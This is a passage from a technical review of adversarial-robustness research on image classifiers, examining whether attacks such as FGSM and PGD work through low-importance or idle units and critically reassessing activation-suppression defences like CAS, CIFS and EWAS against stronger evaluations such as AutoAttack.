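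The main argument against the suspicion starts from the fact that an attacker makes one change to the image, and this change determines the shifts of all the units. Let gᵢ be the gradient of hᵢ with respect to the pixels, which records how much the activation rises as each pixel rises. A small change δ to the image shifts unit i by about gᵢ·δ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. It changes the margin by about (Σ vⱼgⱼ)·δ. If no pixel can move by more than ε, the most damaging small change is

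δ = −ε · sign(Σ vⱼgⱼ)

This is the fast gradient sign method with the margin in place of the loss. Each unit's gradient enters the sum multiplied by the unit's weight. If P and R have gradients of the same size, R has a fiftieth of P's effect on the direction of the attack.

R's shift is then mostly a by-product of changes chosen for their effect on other units. The earlier figure for a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of about 96 times the average weight size, applies only if every change matches the sign of its corresponding weight. If the signs are unrelated to the weights, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.7 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly explain that training on random noise gives little protection because the noise's expected effect on any weighted sum is zero.

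The harm from R is small in any case, because its shift is scaled by only 0.02. Many such units together can still matter, but only if one change to the image pushes many of them in a harmful direction. If the 100 idle units could all respond and had identical gradients, they would influence the attack like a single unit with a weight of −2.0, twice the size of P's. If their gradients were the same size but unrelated, their combined influence would be that of a unit with a weight of about 0.2. Their outgoing weights also need the same sign, because equal shifts would cancel completely if half the weights were +0.02 and half were −0.02. Shared gradients are most plausible where features are spread across overlapping sets of units, an arrangement called superposition.

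An attacker can also aim at a chosen unit. *NAT* (2025) describes image generators that are each trained to disrupt one neuron, and the patterns they add to images visibly resemble the patterns that activate that neuron most. Suri and Evans attacked single units in the layer before the logits. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, attacks succeeded less often when the target unit had a smaller weight into the margin, as the steering argument would suggest. This held for about 400 of the 512 units. The remaining units hardly vary on ordinary images, and attacks on them sometimes succeeded without any clear pattern. An attack has to push such a unit far outside its normal range to reach the required value. Doing so probably disturbs many other units too, so these successes don't show that the unit itself caused the error.

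### Why idle units are hard to find

Part of the steering argument doesn't apply to Q, because its weight is large. But if Q is a ReLU unit with a negative weighted sum, its gradient on the ordinary image is zero. Raising the sum from −0.5 to −0.4, for example, leaves the output at zero, so the margin's gradient doesn't show that the unit could be useful to the attacker. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step based on that gradient, so it can activate Q only by accident.

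PGD has more chances to exploit an inactive unit because it takes repeated steps. If an early step happens to raise Q's sum above zero, later steps can raise it further, because Q's weight into the margin is negative. Later steps tend to push a newly active unit with a positive weight back towards zero. Repeated steps therefore favour the harmful units among those that switch on, but a step still has to switch them on first.

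Work on verification, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit, gives a rough idea of how many idle units an attack can switch on. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls a ReLU "stably inactive" on an image if no allowed change can switch it on. It reports average counts of these units at a limit of 0.1 for MNIST networks trained to be robust, counting each position in a feature map as a separate unit.

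| Network | ReLUs | Stably inactive | Might switch on or off | Largest possible share of idle ReLUs that could switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 400 | 257 | 55 | 18% |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 875 | 546 | 38% |
| Same convolutional design, trained with a provable bound on the loss | 4,804 | 3,130 | 121 | 4% |

The last column assumes that every ReLU that might switch is inactive on the unperturbed image, so the true shares are probably lower. Networks with standard training could have many more reachable units, because that training doesn't discourage large shifts.

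*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) provides an indirect test, in which networks were penalised during adversarial training for having ReLUs that could switch on or off within the perturbation limit. If switching on idle units were a main route for attacks, this penalty should have improved accuracy under PGD. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD changed by less than half a percentage point at each of three limits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, while clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The test isn't decisive, because the penalty also discourages active units from switching off and seems to have reduced the CIFAR-10 network's capacity.

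The steering formula is also limited because a ReLU network is exactly linear only while no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that lines from ordinary images to their adversarial versions crossed more of these linear regions than lines in random directions did. Attacks therefore do switch units, so the gradient at the starting image can't fully predict their effect. We can't tell from the number of crossings whether the units switched on or off, or how much each contributed to the error.

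### Do attacks exploit redundancy?

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) argue in *One Bit Matters* that adversarial examples exploit redundant information. Their simplest case is a network that reports whether two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. They add a third input, x₃, which is irrelevant to the answer, and connect it through two weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1. An adversarial example here is any setting of the three inputs that produces a wrong answer. Of the nine weight combinations, only the one with both weights at zero had no adversarial examples.

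In a version with ReLU units, the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the network can answer "equal" when the units' sum is zero. If x₃ also feeds the first unit with a weight of 1, setting x₃ to 1 when x₁ and x₂ are equal makes that unit output 1, and the network wrongly answers "different".

The paper lists four or six adversarial examples for each of the other eight combinations of weights. The counts of six are puzzling because x₃ has no effect when it is 0, so at most four of the eight possible inputs should produce errors. The ReLU version shows that the basic point still holds.

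For the general case, the paper measures information by entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record something. The redundancy of a network's features is their entropy minus the entropy of the smallest summary that keeps everything they reveal about the label. The main theorem is that if the features keep all the information about the label and adversarial examples exist, the features contain some redundancy. The proof replaces the features of each adversarial image with those of an ordinary one, and this should yield a smaller summary.

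Even if the theorem is correct, it shows only that redundancy is necessary for adversarial examples, not that it is sufficient. Almost any real classifier meets this condition, since its features also reflect things like lighting and background. The proof also has gaps. It assumes that x log x always increases with x, but the function decreases between 0 and about 0.37. The standard result that merging outcomes can't raise entropy repairs this step. But the proof also requires adversarial images to occur with nonzero probability in the data, and it doesn't show that the merged features keep all the information about the label.

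The experimental evidence is suggestive at best. Adversarial images took up more space after compression, as the theory predicts, but the difference depended heavily on the attack. For CIFAR-10, the average compressed size was 741.36 bytes for ordinary images, 872.40 for the fast gradient sign method and 741.56 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes. An attack can evidently succeed while adding almost no measurable complexity. The entropy of the last feature maps also fell as adversarial training made networks more robust, but such training changes many things other than redundancy.

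Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) reached a similar conclusion about features in an earlier paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They compare a classifier's features with those a person would use for the same task, and prove that one unnecessary feature is enough to rule out their strict form of robustness, however accurate the classifier. They limit the attacker by how different the images seem to a person, rather than by how far each pixel moves. An attacker held to the usual pixel limits might therefore be unable to exploit an unnecessary feature. The feature also does harm only if it affects the classifier's decision.

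Neither argument about redundant inputs applies directly to redundant units. An attacker can change x₃ without changing x₁ or x₂, but can't set a redundant unit's activation separately, because it depends on the same pixels as the other units. Exact copies such as D and E always have the same activation, so a copy gives the attacker nothing new. In the ReLU version of the equality network, the unit that x₃ disturbs is essential, because without it the network would classify 1 and 0 as equal.

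The argument works better for units that are redundant only on ordinary images. Suppose D and E both output 2.0 on ordinary images, but an altered image lowers D by 0.4 and raises E by 0.4. If both have a weight of +1 into the margin, the changes cancel and the margin stays at 3.0. With weights of +6 and −4, the margin falls to −1.0. Casper and colleagues measured redundancy on ordinary test images and ignored the last 5% of the variance, so the outputs of units they counted as redundant could diverge under attack, though this would need to be tested.

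### What each argument predicts

An experiment can separate these explanations by giving a network an adversarial image while holding its low-importance units at the values they had for the original image. If the margin recovers, the shifts in those units helped cause the error. Another test is to delete the units and run a new attack on the smaller network.

| Explanation | Low-importance units under attack | Holding them at ordinary values | Deleting them and attacking again |
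|---|---|---|---|
| Idle units switch on | Rarely active units turn on, mostly ones with negative weights into the margin | Restores much of the margin | Raises robust accuracy, unless other units offer an equally easy route |
| Many weak units add up | Small shifts, mostly in the harmful direction | Restores the margin only when applied to many units together | Raises robust accuracy, but lowers clean accuracy if the group does useful work |
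| Units with large weights steer the attack | Shifts much like those from random noise, with harmful and helpful effects cancelling | Changes little | Changes little |
| Attacks use spare input directions | No special pattern, since important units may respond to those directions | No clear prediction | Changes little, whereas suppressing the spare directions helps |

Comparing attacks would also help. If idle units matter because an attack can find and exploit them over repeated steps, they should account for more of the lost margin under PGD than under the single-step fast gradient sign method with the same perturbation limit.

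When Suri and Evans removed nearly half of the units in the layer before the logits, accuracy and robustness barely changed, which fits the steering argument. But they chose the units with the least influence on the answer, rather than those with the smallest ablation effect, so the test mostly covers units like R. A unit like Q, idle but with a large outgoing weight, would have stayed in the network.

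## Do adversarial inputs activate channels that ordinary inputs leave idle?

If attacks exploit units like Q, some channels should be nearly inactive on ordinary images but active on adversarial ones. Bai, Zeng and colleagues found such channels in several networks (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, 2021). This is the strongest direct evidence that attacks work through low-importance units, although the researchers judged importance by how often a channel was active, not by ablation.

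### What changes under attack

Bai and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another adversarially, then attacked both with 20-step PGD. They measured each channel's activation by averaging its feature map in the 512-channel layer just before the logits. In the ordinarily trained network, activations were generally higher on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. A VGG-16 showed the same effect, though many more of its channels stayed at zero.

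They then counted how often each channel was active on test images from a single class, treating a channel as active if its value exceeded 1% of the largest value among all 512 channels. They sorted the channels from most to least often active on the ordinary images. Adversarial versions of the images used the channels more evenly. These versions often activated channels that the ordinary images rarely did, and they activated the most frequently used channels less often.

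Adversarial training narrowed the gap in activation size between ordinary and adversarial inputs and made their channel activation frequencies more similar. But many of the rarely used channels, roughly the 350th to the 500th in the ranking, still activated more often on adversarial inputs. Bai and colleagues found similar patterns on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, and in a ResNet-152 given 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

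*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined the same layer of a ResNet-18 but sorted the channels by their weight into the true class's logit. It calls a channel negatively relevant if raising its activation lowers that logit or leaves it unchanged. Ordinary images mainly activated positively relevant channels, while adversarial images amplified negatively relevant ones. In an adversarially trained network, about 150 negatively relevant channels were still much more active under attack. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) reports that attacks also weaken the positively relevant channels.

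Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because an attack can flip the prediction only by raising activations that count against the true class or lowering those that count for it. The arithmetic doesn't require the rising channels to include ones that are normally idle for that class, so that finding is informative. Activation counts don't measure how much of the lost margin passes through those channels.

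The 1% threshold makes this problem worse, because a channel just above it counts as much as the strongest channel in the layer. The threshold can also move if it is set separately for each image. For example, if an attack lowers the strongest activation from 5.0 to 3.0, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and a channel that stays at 0.04 changes from idle to active. This shift is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since activations generally rose under attack. Bai and colleagues also saw the same general pattern with thresholds of 0.5% and 5% in adversarially trained networks.

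### Idle for one class, or for all?

Bai and colleagues describe the rarely active channels as redundant and less important for predicting the class. But the comparison by Molchanov and colleagues showed that activity does not reliably indicate importance.

The one-class design is a bigger problem. In a network with ten classes and 50 channels per class, each responding only to signs of its own class, ordinary airplanes would activate the 50 airplane channels and leave the other 450 idle. If an attack made the network classify the airplanes as the other nine classes in equal numbers, each of those 450 channels would activate for about 11% of the images, and the airplane channels would go idle.

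These channels would show the pattern that Bai and colleagues found if we sorted them by how often ordinary airplane images activate them. Yet all of them matter, because deleting the 50 ship channels would ruin the network's accuracy on ships. Real networks aren't divided so neatly, but specialised units like the waterfall unit in the Places AlexNet are common.

Bai and colleagues report that the pattern holds across classes, but counting one class at a time doesn't remove the difficulty, because a channel can be among the least active for airplanes and among the most active for ships. The dog photographs are a somewhat better test because they cover more than a hundred breeds, but a channel that no dog activates may still be essential for recognising cars.

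A more informative comparison would include ordinary images of the class the network wrongly chooses. If an adversarial airplane classified as a ship activates only the channels that ordinary ships activate, the attack has imitated a ship internally without using idle units. Channels that activate for the adversarial image but for neither ordinary airplanes nor ordinary ships are much better candidates for Q. Researchers could then ablate these channels to check whether they are unimportant for all classes.

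Yan and colleagues' negatively relevant channels are even weaker candidates. A channel with a large negative weight into "airplane" strongly influences that logit, and the network may use it to recognise ships. The sign of a channel's weight into one logit also doesn't determine whether the channel reduces the margin. For example, a channel with a weight of −0.5 into "cat" and −1.0 into "dog" lowers both logits but raises the margin of "cat" over "dog" by 0.5 for each unit of activation.

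### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

Bai and colleagues tried to turn their finding into a defence. If attacks need the idle channels, keeping those channels quiet should make the network more robust. Their method, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), adds a small module to one of the later layers and trains it together with the network on adversarial images. The module works in four steps:

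1. It averages each channel's feature map into one number.
2. An extra linear classifier, with one weight for every pair of channel and class, predicts the image's class from these averages.
3. The module selects the extra classifier's weights for one class. During training this is the true class, and afterwards it is the class the extra classifier predicts.
4. It multiplies each channel's feature map by the selected weight and passes the result to the next layer.

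A channel that contributes little to the selected class should get a weight near zero, which would stop it from passing on a disturbance. The module therefore suppresses different channels for different classes and removes none permanently.

The reported gains looked substantial. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CAS raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 86.79%, accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.50% to 48.88%, and accuracy under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 48.97% to 53.33%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, CAS raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 50.90% to 67.17%. The reweighting seemed essential, because a network with the extra classifier but no reweighting scored only 44.20% under PGD-20.

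Under AutoAttack, the 16-point gain with TRADES shrank to less than one point, an increase from 47.46% to 48.38%. With standard adversarial training, the gain was 2.8 points at the end of training, but 0.8 points when each network was tested at its best stage. Bai and colleagues took these smaller gains as confirming that the improvement was real.

A gap this large between attacks can be a sign of gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that attacks rely on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that such a defence can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of adversarial images.

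### Attacking the module itself

An attacker can also target the extra classifier in CAS, because misleading it makes the module apply the wrong class's weights. To account for this, Bai and colleagues attacked the main network and the extra classifier together, weighting their losses as in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the weighting and recorded the most damaging result. The table shows the results for a CAS network, apparently with two modules, under 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100). The network's clean accuracy was 86.73%.

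| Target of the attack | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.24% |
| Final answer and extra classifiers, balanced as in training | 50.62% |
| Both extra classifiers | 46.55% |
| First extra classifier only | 43.22% |
| Second extra classifier only | 87.72% |

Attacking only the final answer raised the CAS network's accuracy above its level on unchanged images. It scored 43.22% when the attack concentrated on one extra classifier. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 without CAS scored 44.72%, so CAS made the network slightly less robust under the strongest attack.

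Bai and colleagues had already found a hint of the problem. When they attacked their network with Margin Decomposition, its accuracy was lower if the attack targeted only the CAS module (46.27%) than if it targeted the module and the final answer together (49.56%). Both figures were still higher than the 43.35% scored by the network without CAS.

Yan and colleagues proposed Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), which also adds a small classifier to a layer but uses the classifier's two highest logits instead of one predicted class. CIFS computes how much each channel would raise the sum of those two logits, then converts the result into a non-negative multiplier. Channels that would lower the sum get multipliers near zero.

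Using the top two classes makes the module more robust, because the true class's channels often stay in use even when an attack changes the top prediction. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the true class had the highest logit for 46.62% of images but was among the top two for 71.71%.

A version of CIFS that mostly switched off negatively relevant channels raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.64% to 49.87%. A version that also favoured the most relevant channels reached 51.23%. Under PGD-100, with the attacker again choosing the target, CIFS reached 48.70%, about four points above the network without it.

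Most of that advantage came from the last stage of training, when adversarially trained networks tend to overfit and lose robustness. When each ResNet-18 was tested at its best stage, the network scored 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. A wider network, also tested at its best stage, scored 52.03% with CIFS and 54.17% without it. Combining CIFS with TRADES also lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%. CIFS may therefore have helped mainly by limiting overfitting. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting the channels improves robustness.

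### Later evaluations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested both defences with their original code. The table compares AutoAttack results for adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | No added module | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, end of training | 41.90% | 44.74% | – |
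| Yan and colleagues, end of training | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% |

Yan and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's component attacks, and their 1.3-point deficit for CAS amounts to 26 of 2,000 images. The 2026 results from Gonçalves and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They tested two networks on three datasets with three kinds of adversarial training, and in all 18 combinations CAS and CIFS both scored lower under AutoAttack than the network without a module. PGD-20 would again have been misleading, since CIFS raised accuracy under that attack from 49.12% to 51.30% in the ResNet-18 in the table.

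AutoAttack can also give misleading results. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) reports 65.31% for CAS under two of AutoAttack's component attacks, about 19 points above the highest figure in the table. The attacks may have ignored the CAS module, as Yan and colleagues' least successful attack did. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need tuning to each defence.

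The main subject of the 2022 paper is Element-Wise Activation Scaling (EWAS), a finer-grained version of CAS. EWAS gives each position in a feature map its own multiplier, because scaling a whole channel may discard useful information along with the disturbance. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), the journal version, bases the method on the observation that adversarial images change only some of the values within an activation.

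The main reported result for EWAS was an increase in accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, from 44.70% with ordinary adversarial training to 82.35%. But that attack gave the extra classifier's loss a weight of only 0.01. With a weight of 10, accuracy fell to 46.79%, which reduced the gain from nearly 38 points to about two. The 2023 abstract still gives the higher figure.

The EWAS results also cast doubt on a belief behind CAS. Bai and colleagues argue that, within one network, robustness improves as activation frequencies on adversarial images get closer to those on ordinary images. EWAS made the two sets of activations *less* alike than adversarial training alone did, yet the network was no less robust under the strongest attack in the paper. A small gap in activations therefore isn't necessary for whatever robustness these networks have.

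Silencing weak activations has also worked poorly as a defence. Bai and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All, an earlier defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, here the top 20%. It scored 50.72% under PGD-20 but only 16.72% under a stronger PGD attack with 100 steps.

More recent defences adjust suspicious activations instead of removing them. In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that even activations that contribute to errors contain useful information about the true class. Gonçalves and colleagues' module, A3, learns to divide the channels into two groups for each image and scale each group down by a different amount. It raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%.

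One of their control experiments bears more closely on low-importance units. The table compares ways of running A3 in the same kind of network.

| Treatment of the channels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled down by A3 | 84.37% | 47.28% |
| Left unchanged | 85.11% | 46.72% |
| One group set to zero | 85.04% | 46.55% |
| The other group set to zero | 32.40% | 15.13% |

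Silencing one whole group of channels had almost no effect on ordinary images, so the group was unimportant on this measure. If these channels had been a major weak point, silencing them should have improved robustness, but robustness fell by 0.17 points. The channels in the group vary from image to image, so this doesn't test a fixed set of spare units. The network was also trained with A3, which may already have made those channels less harmful. Even with the A3 module switched off, the network kept about four-fifths of its advantage over ordinary adversarial training, so most of the gain came from how it was trained.

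### Does a failed defence undermine the finding?

The activation patterns don't depend on whether CAS works. Bai and colleagues measured them in networks without the module, and Yan and colleagues saw a similar rise in channels that count against the true class, even though they rejected CAS. If suppressing the idle channels had made networks reliably more robust, that would have suggested that their activity helps cause the errors. CAS's failure under stronger attacks removes most of that support.

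The failure is also only weak evidence that the idle channels are harmless, because CAS's suppression came with a new weakness, which the successful attack exploited. Yan and colleagues add that Bai and colleagues never showed that CAS suppressed the intended channels. Even a perfect module might not have helped, since the network trains alongside it and could come to depend on other units that are equally easy to attack.

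*Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) argues that measurements of how channels respond to attacks mainly show correlations and don't reveal how each channel causes the network to fail. Holding the suspect channels at their ordinary values during an attack would directly test whether they contribute to the failure, without adding a module or retraining the network.

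### A parallel result from 2025

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found a similar effect in features rather than channels. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then counted the active features in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using 100,000 images per condition.

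| Part of the network | Ordinary images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Third block | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Fourth and last block | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last block, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, while images from the single-step method activated hardly any more than ordinary images. This difference would be expected if attacks need repeated steps to exploit idle features.

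The counts have the same limitation as Bai and colleagues' frequencies, because a feature that is idle on one image may be important for many others. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also need many small features to describe an unfamiliar pattern, even if the pattern is only a modest change for the network. The single-step method can also fool ordinarily trained networks, so an error probably doesn't require a large increase in active features. Some of the features that PGD activates may be side effects of pushing the image further than is needed to produce the wrong answer.

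## Are the units that shift most under attack important on ordinary inputs?

Bai and colleagues counted how often channels became active under attack, but these counts don't measure how much each channel's activation changed. If low-importance units are the easiest to disturb, units that shift more should generally have smaller ablation effects. In most published comparisons, however, the more important units shift most. But each comparison measures importance or shift in a way that could contribute to that result.

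### Comparing two rankings

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2019. They define the shift of unit i as

sᵢ = (1/N) Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)|

where the sum runs over N pairs of an ordinary image x and its adversarial version x′, and hᵢ is the unit's activation. For a feature map, the bars stand for the absolute difference averaged over all positions in the map.

They measured importance in targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. A unit's importance on an adversarial image is its contribution to the logit of that class:

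φᵢ = hᵢ(x′) × wᵢ

where wᵢ is the unit's weight into the target class's logit. The researchers attacked a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, kept the images that the network then put in the target class, and ranked the units in the layer before the logits by both measures. The rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes, with an average of 0.428. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes and above 0.40 for more than half. Units that shifted more therefore tended to contribute more to the wrong answer. The link is moderate, since a correlation of 0.428 means that one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

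They also compared the 20 most-shifted units with the 20 most important ones, using a score based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.554, which is hard to interpret because the reported scores don't fit the paper's formula. Under that formula, the lowest possible score is 0.5, for two lists with no unit in common, but the paper reports a score of 0.46. If the software counted each replacement as two edits, 0.554 would mean that about 11 of the 20 units appeared in both lists in the same order.

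### Importance on the wrong images

The formula for φ uses the activation on the adversarial image, so a large shift can itself make a unit important. Three made-up units show how this can happen.

| Unit | Ordinary activation | Activation under attack | Weight into the target's logit | Shift | Importance (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| G | 2.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
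| H | 4.0 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

F is inactive on the ordinary image, so ablating it there would change nothing. It still gets a high importance score, entirely because of its shift. F behaves like the suspected weak point Q, but in this comparison it would count as evidence that important units shift most.

The formula can also understate a unit's importance. Suppose H has a large weight into the true class's logit. The network then relies on H for the ordinary image, and the attack does much of its damage by weakening H. Yet H scores only 0.1, because φ measures only support for the target class. The correlation of 0.428 could therefore overstate or understate the link between shift and ordinary importance.

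More recent work suggests that which units count as important depends heavily on the images used to measure importance. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They scored its units by multiplying each activation by its gradient, once for ordinary images and once for adversarial versions of them, and looked for units that ranked in the top 2% only on the adversarial versions. There were few such units in the first three layers, but they made up 30% to 40% of the top 2% in the middle layers and peaked at 60% to 70% in the later ones.

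The share then fell sharply in the last layer or two, the part of the network closest to where Zhang and colleagues measured importance. The attack also made each image's internal representation resemble that of a second image, so many of the newly important units may be the ones that matter for ordinary images like the second.

### Absolute and relative shift

The measure sᵢ is absolute, so it tends to be larger for units with large activations. A unit that moves from 10.0 to 11.0 has a shift of 1.0, while one that moves from 0.1 to 0.4 has a shift of only 0.3, even though its activation has quadrupled. Large activations also raise φ, so differences in activation size between units could on their own produce a positive correlation between sᵢ and φ.

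Two networks can give the same output on every image but have different rankings of their units by absolute shift. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant term by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. It makes the unit's absolute shift ten times larger, while its ablation effect, φ and relative shift stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues reported only layer averages for their relative measure, which divides the shift in a unit's activation by its ordinary size. In their ordinarily trained VGG-16 under PGD at 8/255, the average rose from 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 in the thirteenth. In an adversarially trained network of the same design, it rose from 0.42 to 0.66. The shift therefore grows with depth, and adversarial training reduces it, even after allowing for the size of the activations.

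These averages don't settle whether the less important units *within* a layer have larger relative shifts, because Zhang and colleagues never compared the relative measure with importance. The measure would also be unreliable for that comparison after ReLU, where ordinary activations close to zero inflate the ratio. Raising the perturbation limit from 1/255 to 2/255 nearly quadrupled the average after the twelfth ReLU, but raising the limit further to 8/255 left the average about the same. The ratio is undefined for units that are exactly zero on the ordinary image, and the suspicion is mainly about those units.

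### Scaling down the most-shifted units

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem with φ because it measures importance by accuracy on ordinary images. They took the 10% of units in the VGG-16 with the largest shifts and multiplied their outputs by a factor β. Setting β to 1 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 0 ablates the units. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units drawn at random from the remaining 90%, and averaged the results of three draws.

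Scaling down the most-shifted units quickly reduced clean accuracy, which collapsed at a β of about 0.7. Scaling down the control units by the same factor reduced it only slightly. As a group, the most-shifted units were far more important on ordinary images than the control units. This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.428 against the suspicion that low-importance units are more vulnerable.

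It doesn't remove the problem with absolute shift. Units with large activations are more likely to be in the top 10%, and reducing a large activation by 30% removes more of the next layer's input than reducing a small one by 30%. A fairer control would use units with similar ordinary activations but smaller shifts. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which layers they scaled. If they scaled units in every layer, the losses could build up from layer to layer, which would help explain why such a mild reduction destroyed the network's accuracy.

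At β = 0.95, scaling down either group had a similar effect on clean accuracy, but scaling down the most-shifted units gave higher accuracy under attack. At lower values the order reversed, because the network was losing its ability to classify anything. The gain at 0.95 suggests that the most-shifted units carry some of the attack's effect while also contributing much to the classification of ordinary inputs, like unit B in the first example. However, it is weak evidence about robustness, because the attacks used a limit of only 2/255. The intact network still classified 20.6% of images correctly under PGD at that limit, compared with 0.1% at 8/255.

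The researchers then trained networks adversarially, with an added penalty on shifts in selected units. The table shows the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

| Units with a penalty on their shifts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Most-shifted 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Penalising all units helped less than penalising the top 10%, which suggests that the network's weak points don't lie mainly among units with small absolute shifts. But the penalty is itself an absolute difference, so it only slightly penalises a weakly active unit whose activation doubles. The largest gain is also just 2.2 points, and the researchers didn't test the networks with AutoAttack.

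### Fragile and null units in the first layer

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) measures importance by ablation on unattacked images. The researchers removed the filters of a network's first convolutional layer one at a time and recorded accuracy after each removal. They call a filter "fragile" if accuracy without it is below the average over all the removals, and "null" if it is above. The paper also uses the term "robust" neurons but doesn't define them as a third class, and the filters it proposes to compress under that name are the null ones.

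The word "fragile" is misleading here because it means that the network relies on the filter, not that an attack easily disturbs it. Splitting the filters at the average also guarantees that some count as fragile, even in a layer where removing any single filter makes almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the fast gradient sign method. For each test image, they calculated how far each filter's output moved and compared the average shift of the fragile filters with that of the null ones. In a ResNet-50, 37% of the filters were fragile, and their average shift was larger than the null filters' for about 89% of the images. The paper's results section attributes these figures to a network trained on MNIST for ten passes through the data, but its conclusion attributes them to one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes.

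The attack therefore moved the more important filters further, which again goes against the suspicion. But the 89% is a share of images, and it would be just as high if the fragile filters shifted only slightly more in each one. The result is also easy to explain without any targeting by the attack, because these filters are in the first layer, where filters with large weights pass on more of any change to the pixels. Those filters also tend to produce stronger outputs, so removing them does more damage. Comparing filters with weights of similar size would show whether weight size alone explains the result.

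The one-step attack also limits the finding, because it can rarely exploit units that take several steps to switch on. The result for first-layer filters therefore can't be extended to idle units in later layers or to stronger attacks.

The study's defence strengthens the fragile filters and compresses the null ones, and the researchers report that this improves robustness. Zhang and colleagues, however, reported better robustness after slightly weakening the units that shifted most. The two studies changed different layers and both used weak attacks, so the results don't strictly conflict, but neither can be taken as a general rule about which units to strengthen.

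### Units that attacks promote and suppress

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) come closer to a fair comparison in a late layer. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, they ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scene photographs and measured the effect on each class separately. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

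When the researchers altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the activity of those four units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. They then attacked 1,000 images with various target classes and recorded the absolute change in each unit's peak activation. The units that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

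This result avoids the circularity in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, since the importance ranking came from ordinary images. It also shows that units can matter much more for one class than for overall accuracy. Without the 20 most important units for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. If units were ranked by their effect on overall accuracy, many of these could have looked unimportant, and attacks could have seemed to move mostly unimportant units.

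The remaining weakness is that the shift is absolute. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) used relative changes instead. They ranked the units of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by importance to each class, using two methods. One removes a unit and measures how far the class's logit falls on ordinary images. The other uses a separate model trained on images and text to compare the unit's activity with the class name. The table shows average changes in activation under 50-step PGD, but they don't specify which ranking they used for these results.

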